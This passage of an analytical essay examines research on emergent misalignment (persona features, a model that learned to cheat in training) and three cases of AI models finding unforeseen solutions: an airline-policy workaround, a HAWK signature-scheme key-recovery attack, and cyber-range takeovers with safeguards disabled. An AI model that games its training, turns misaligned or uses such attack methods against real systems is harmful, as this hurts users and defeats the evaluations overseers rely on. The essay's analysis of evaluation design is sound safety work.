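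Evidence from inside models supports some version of this explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's hidden states into features that each respond to a recognisable kind of text. The feature that did most to push GPT-4o towards misalignment responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues changed features of this kind in four open models. Strengthening a single feature caused a normal model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and similar changes returned misaligned models almost to normal. Web documents that activated the features often told stories about villains.

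Those researchers found the features by studying models that were already misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted a persona direction before any misaligned model existed and then tested it against random directions, which makes that direction a more convincing cause. Still, a feature for harmful content in general might behave much like a feature for a character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to describing models in such human terms and looks for an explanation in how similarly the original model represents different data. The effect of question format fits that account well and resembles the role of surface similarity in human memory.

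Analogy and personas are easier to tell apart as explanations when the training data is harmless. Evans's team trained models to answer with bird names that were common in the 19th century but have since fallen out of use. Some of the models then behaved as though they were living in that century, and named the electric telegraph as a recent invention. The bird names contain no relation that could carry over to inventions, but both answers suit a speaker from that period.

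A more decisive experiment would compare models trained on two datasets that suggest equally bad characters but differ in structure. In one, the assistant would conceal a harm, and in the other it would openly encourage recklessness. If a general persona transfers, both models should misbehave in similar ways elsewhere. If a relation transfers, the model trained on concealment should mostly deceive people, and the other should mostly encourage risks. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) did not include this test, but it measured eight kinds of behaviour separately and found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could differ markedly in which behaviours had changed. This is evidence against a single evil persona and is consistent with analogical transfer, though several distinct personas would explain it equally well.

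The Anthropic study is clearer evidence for the persona explanation. The documents about cheating did not change the cheating itself, so any relation the model could have copied was still there, but the wider misalignment disappeared. Analogy may shape which harmful behaviours appear, but it does not explain well why they appear at all.

### Predicting the change from the data

Ideally, developers would know before training whether a dataset will have this effect. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a test of how well this can be predicted. Each question names a model, a dataset and a type of failure, such as flattery or deception, and asks whether fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make that failure significantly more common. The 426 test questions covered datasets that the forecasting system had not seen and models stronger than any it had learned from.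 The correct answer was yes for about 22% of the questions.

Leading language models did about as well as guessing. On a version with equal numbers of yes and no answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. The researchers' own system reached 69.7%. In that system, one language model reads the dataset and another rates how strongly the dataset encourages each failure. A simple formula then combines those ratings with how common the failure usually is and how prone the model was to it before training on the dataset.

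| Forecaster | Chance of ranking a real failure above a non-failure |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 |
| Best leading model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.65 |
| Open model trained on past results | 0.68 |
| The researchers' system | 0.80 |

The formula relied far more on the dataset's strongest push towards any kind of misbehaviour than on its push towards the particular failure in question. This is what we would expect from a general persona. Evaluators can therefore partly predict whether a disposition will transfer without working out how the two domains are connected.

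The system's predictions have been accurate mainly for multiple-choice answers. When Chen, Lee and colleagues used its ratings to remove suspect examples from real training data, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear. They tested only fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time, so the results may not extend to reinforcement learning, which is how the Anthropic model learned to cheat. The system also works only if someone names each failure in advance. Chen, Lee and colleagues propose forecasting whether a dataset will cause any misalignment, which they could test by withholding some types of failure when training the system.

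## Solutions that evaluators did not plan for

Emergent misalignment surprised experts by changing how a model tends to behave. In three other recent cases, a model surprised people by how it solved a problem, so these cases bear more directly on whether far transfer makes plans harder to foresee. For each case, this section covers what the testers expected, what the model did, whether the key step came from another field, and whether the test caught the outcome anyway.

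### A ticket that nobody could change

τ²-bench is a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, in which a model has to help a customer while following a company's written policy. In one task, a stressed customer wants to reschedule a flight but has a Basic Economy ticket, and the airline's policy does not allow changes to those. The designers expected the model to refuse.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had found a way to reschedule a customer's flight. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds*, the model's solution relied on a policy that allows cabin upgrades on every reservation, including Basic Economy. The customer would first upgrade to Economy or Business, then reschedule the flight under the rules for the new ticket. AI News' *Claude Opus 4.5 sets new benchmark for coding agents and safety* reports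 that the benchmark scored this as a failure.

The policy contained everything the model needed, so the key step probably didn't come from another field. People use the same manoeuvre elsewhere, for example when a company changes the legal form of a payment to get a lower tax rate, and the model may have learned the pattern from such cases. But it could also have gone through the actions the policy allows and checked what each made possible. That explanation is simpler, and the published example contains no evidence against it.

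The result was surprising mostly because the test's designers had overlooked a consequence of the policy and accepted only the outcome they had in mind. The test recorded that the model had departed from the expected answer, but anyone who saw only the score would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task. In a test for dangerous abilities, the same kind of error would make a model look safer than it is. This is a single anecdote that Anthropic chose to publicise, so it doesn't show how often models do such things.

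### A symmetry that experts had described

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method that lets a computer check who it is communicating with. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers and entered it in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition to choose new standards. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced a much faster attack. Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's models, had found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on this kind of scheme, and mostly advised it on managing the project.

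The attack was not a complete surprise, because experts already knew what a successful one might need, although they did not know whether it existed. HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, in which an attacker has to find a hidden set of short steps. Van Gent and Pulles (*HAWK*, May 2025) showed that an attacker who knew one more symmetry of this lattice, beyond the obvious ones, could halve the scheme's security bits. They did not supply such a symmetry, and they noted that their work did not affect HAWK's security. In its report on the second round, NIST encouraged more study of the underlying problem but observed that existing techniques did not seem to apply to the number system that HAWK uses.

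The model found the missing symmetry. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, explain how the attack works. HAWK's numbers are combinations of powers of a number ζ that gives 1 when multiplied by itself enough times. In a miniature version where ζ⁴ = −1, every number has the form

*a* + *b*ζ + *c*ζ² + *d*ζ³,

where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are whole numbers. Earlier attacks on the problem behind HAWK had used complex conjugation, the mirror-image operation that turns *i* into −*i*. The new attack replaces ζ with −ζ instead, which gives

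*a* − *b*ζ + *c*ζ² − *d*ζ³.

Only the odd powers of ζ change sign. In the miniature version we can take ζ² to be *i*, so the numbers that stay the same are *a* + *ci*, the Gaussian integers from Erdős's grid. HAWK's full versions use 512 or 1,024 powers of ζ instead of four.

This symmetry lets an attacker write down a new lattice from the public key alone, with half as many dimensions as the original. One of its shortest vectors records how the secret key changes when ζ becomes −ζ, and an attacker can work back from that to a usable key. Each step has a clear origin:

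| Step | Where the method came from |
|---|---|
| Build the smaller lattice from the public key | New, though earlier attacks had used complex conjugation on the same problem |
| Find its shortest vectors | An algorithm that Ducas published in 2023, with a new proof that it works on this lattice |
| Turn a shortest vector into a working key | The method of van Gent and Pulles |

The HAWK attack is near transfer at most. Ducas and Pulles are on the team that designed HAWK, so the methods for two of the three steps came partly or wholly from its designers. The first step is original, but it uses another symmetry of the number system that HAWK already used. In the unit distance problem, by contrast, the model had to bring advanced number theory into a question about points on a plane.

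*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's assessment, similarly finds no fundamentally new mathematics in the attack and attributes the attack to a much more thorough use of known tools.

Human specialists were also close. Two days after the announcement, Mureau and Pellet-Mary submitted *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (2026), which describes a smaller improvement. They had probably begun the work before they heard of the model's attack. Their method uses the part of the number system that complex conjugation leaves unchanged. For HAWK-512, it needs to find shortest vectors in at most 385 dimensions, compared with 513 for the earlier proven method and 257 for the model's.

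"Halved" is a fair description of the model's attack, but only by one of two estimates. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, where each extra bit doubles the work of an attack:

| Version | Designers' estimate | Upper limit from the proof | Estimate by the designers' own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 150 bits | 108 bits | about 81 bits |
| HAWK-1024 | 288 bits | 182 bits | about 147 bits |

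Even 81 bits is far more work than Straznickas and Weis attempted. They ran the attack on HAWK-256, a weaker version that the designers offered as a challenge, and recovered secret keys within a few hours on one server.

A working attack is easy to check, so the review process confirmed this one quickly. Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026) reports that a cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of its public release, and that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next morning. The designers had known about the attack since June, so they had more than one night to decide.

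### A network with no planned way in

The third case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests leading models. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In its earlier ranges, experts arranged the weaknesses in a sequence, so AISI could measure how far a model got. In a 32-step range called The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and reached the end in 3 of 10 attempts.

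AISI planted no route through a harder range called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model could discover and exploit a route for itself. The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. A security firm helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber security authority, helped to review its design. The models received only a goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

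AISI expected the range to hold "for a lot longer" than it did, as Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports. The run counts below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), and the times and costs from Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
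|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed in every run | – | – |

An unrelated fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, the refusals and other protections that apply in public use. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for attacks and responding to them. Some Windows defences were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services. Most importantly, a misconfigured router gave the models better initial access than AISI had intended.

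The router mistake can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time. It may have been necessary, but AISI would have to correct the router and rerun the test to find out. AISI also thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could each have improved the results.

Zorz quotes AISI's description of the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The work drew on the study of communication protocols, operating system internals and cryptography. Few people are expert in all three, but all are ordinary parts of computer security, so the distance in knowledge domain is short in Barnett and Ceci's terms. A list of specialities can't rule out that one crucial idea came from further away, so the answer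 to the third question is less certain here than for HAWK.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times in a row, which is some evidence against a rare flash of insight. If success had depended on an idea that occurred to the model in only half of its runs, the chance of 12 straight successes would have been about 1 in 4,000. But a distant analogy could still occur to a model every time, or the model could have succeeded in different ways in different runs.

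Ordinary improvement within the field may be enough to explain the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures to GPT-6 Astra's successes. Irregular, a security testing company, compared the two models on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Success rates rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, though neither model solved any in the top category. Gains like these can have a large effect on a long task. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and a single mistake ends it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in about 1% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in about 82%. Real models can retry a failed step, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but a sudden success does not necessarily require a new kind of idea.

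Zero Energy supports the case for testing outcomes, because AISI defined success by what the model achieved and so caught a solution it had not foreseen. OpenAI defines its highest level of cyber risk similarly. One way a model can reach that level is by devising and carrying out new strategies against well-defended targets when given only a general goal, wherever the ideas come from.

### Persistence, breadth or a faulty test

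Here are the answers to the four questions side by side:

| | Airline task | HAWK | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the testers expected** | A refusal | No usable extra symmetry | A range that would hold for much longer |
| **What the model did** | Upgraded the ticket, then changed the flight | Found the symmetry and built an attack on it | Took control in every completed run |
| **Key step from another field** | No sign of it | No | No sign of it, but less certain |
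| **Whether the test caught the outcome** | Only as a failure | Yes | Yes |

On this evidence, none of the three is a case of far transfer. The verdict on HAWK is the best supported, because published papers show where each part of the attack came from.

As in the unit distance problem, persistence with an unpromising idea seems to explain part of the HAWK result. Anthropic describes several copies of the model working together, two of which considered the key idea. One rejected it too early as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work. A lone researcher who made the first copy's mistake might never have returned to the idea.

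But the model did not always persist like this without prompting. In a separate project that Anthropic announced at the same time, the same model attacked a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. At first it made no serious attempt, on the grounds that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. The researcher had to tell it repeatedly to look for something new and not to switch to an easier target. It then worked for days and found an attack between 200 and 800 times faster than the previous best.

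Persistence also doesn't explain the difference between the two models that solved Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra, so it was evidently better at the work, not just more persistent. The airline task requires little persistence.

Breadth within one field fits both HAWK and Zero Energy better. Mythos Preview began with an extensive literature review, and its attack combines methods from several papers on lattices. The Zero Energy models combined three specialities within security. Such breadth raises a milder form of the worry about unforeseen combinations, since a team of specialists can miss a route even when each works in the right field. This problem is also easier to fix, because evaluators know which specialists to bring together.

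Faulty design explains most of the airline result and an unknown share of the Zero Energy result. It played no obvious role in the HAWK case, where the attack exploited a weakness in the scheme itself.

Three cases are too few to show how often far transfer surprises evaluators, and they are only the ones that somebody noticed and published. Evaluators might be more likely to miss a method that a model borrowed from a remote field, particularly if their test checked only for familiar methods.

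### What testers would have to record

The HAWK case is easier to judge than the others because experts had written down their expectations before the attack. Van Gent and Pulles had described the missing piece, and NIST had said which techniques seemed not to apply. Evaluators could deliberately do the same before a test by listing the routes they consider possible, the fields each route draws on, and the probability that the model will succeed. This would keep hindsight from influencing the comparison between what they expected and what the model did.

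They would also need the model's full reasoning and a log of everything it read, up to the point where the key idea first appears. Anthropic published the reasoning behind the main idea in the AES attack. This kind of record can show whether the model had just read a paper containing the idea or had compared the problem to something in another field. It would still omit anything the model used without mentioning.

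Specialists would then have to trace the key step to its source. Straznickas and Weis thank HAWK's designers for helping them credit parts of the attack properly, and add that AI-assisted work makes proper credit harder to give. If far transfer is suspected, the specialists should come from both fields, since someone who knows only the target field may mistake an established method from elsewhere for a new one.

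To help separate finding an idea from carrying it out, AISI could give GPT-5.6 Sol the key idea from a successful run as a hint and retest it on Zero Energy. If it then succeeded, its earlier attempts would have failed mainly because it didn't find the idea, as with Gick and Holyoak's students. If it still failed, the newer models' advantage would lie at least partly in carrying out the idea. Neither result would show which field the idea came from, so AISI would still need the specialists' judgement.

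Publishing the details of a route into a network could help attackers. AISI could instead let outside specialists examine the records privately, then publish only how many different routes the models used and which field each key step came from.
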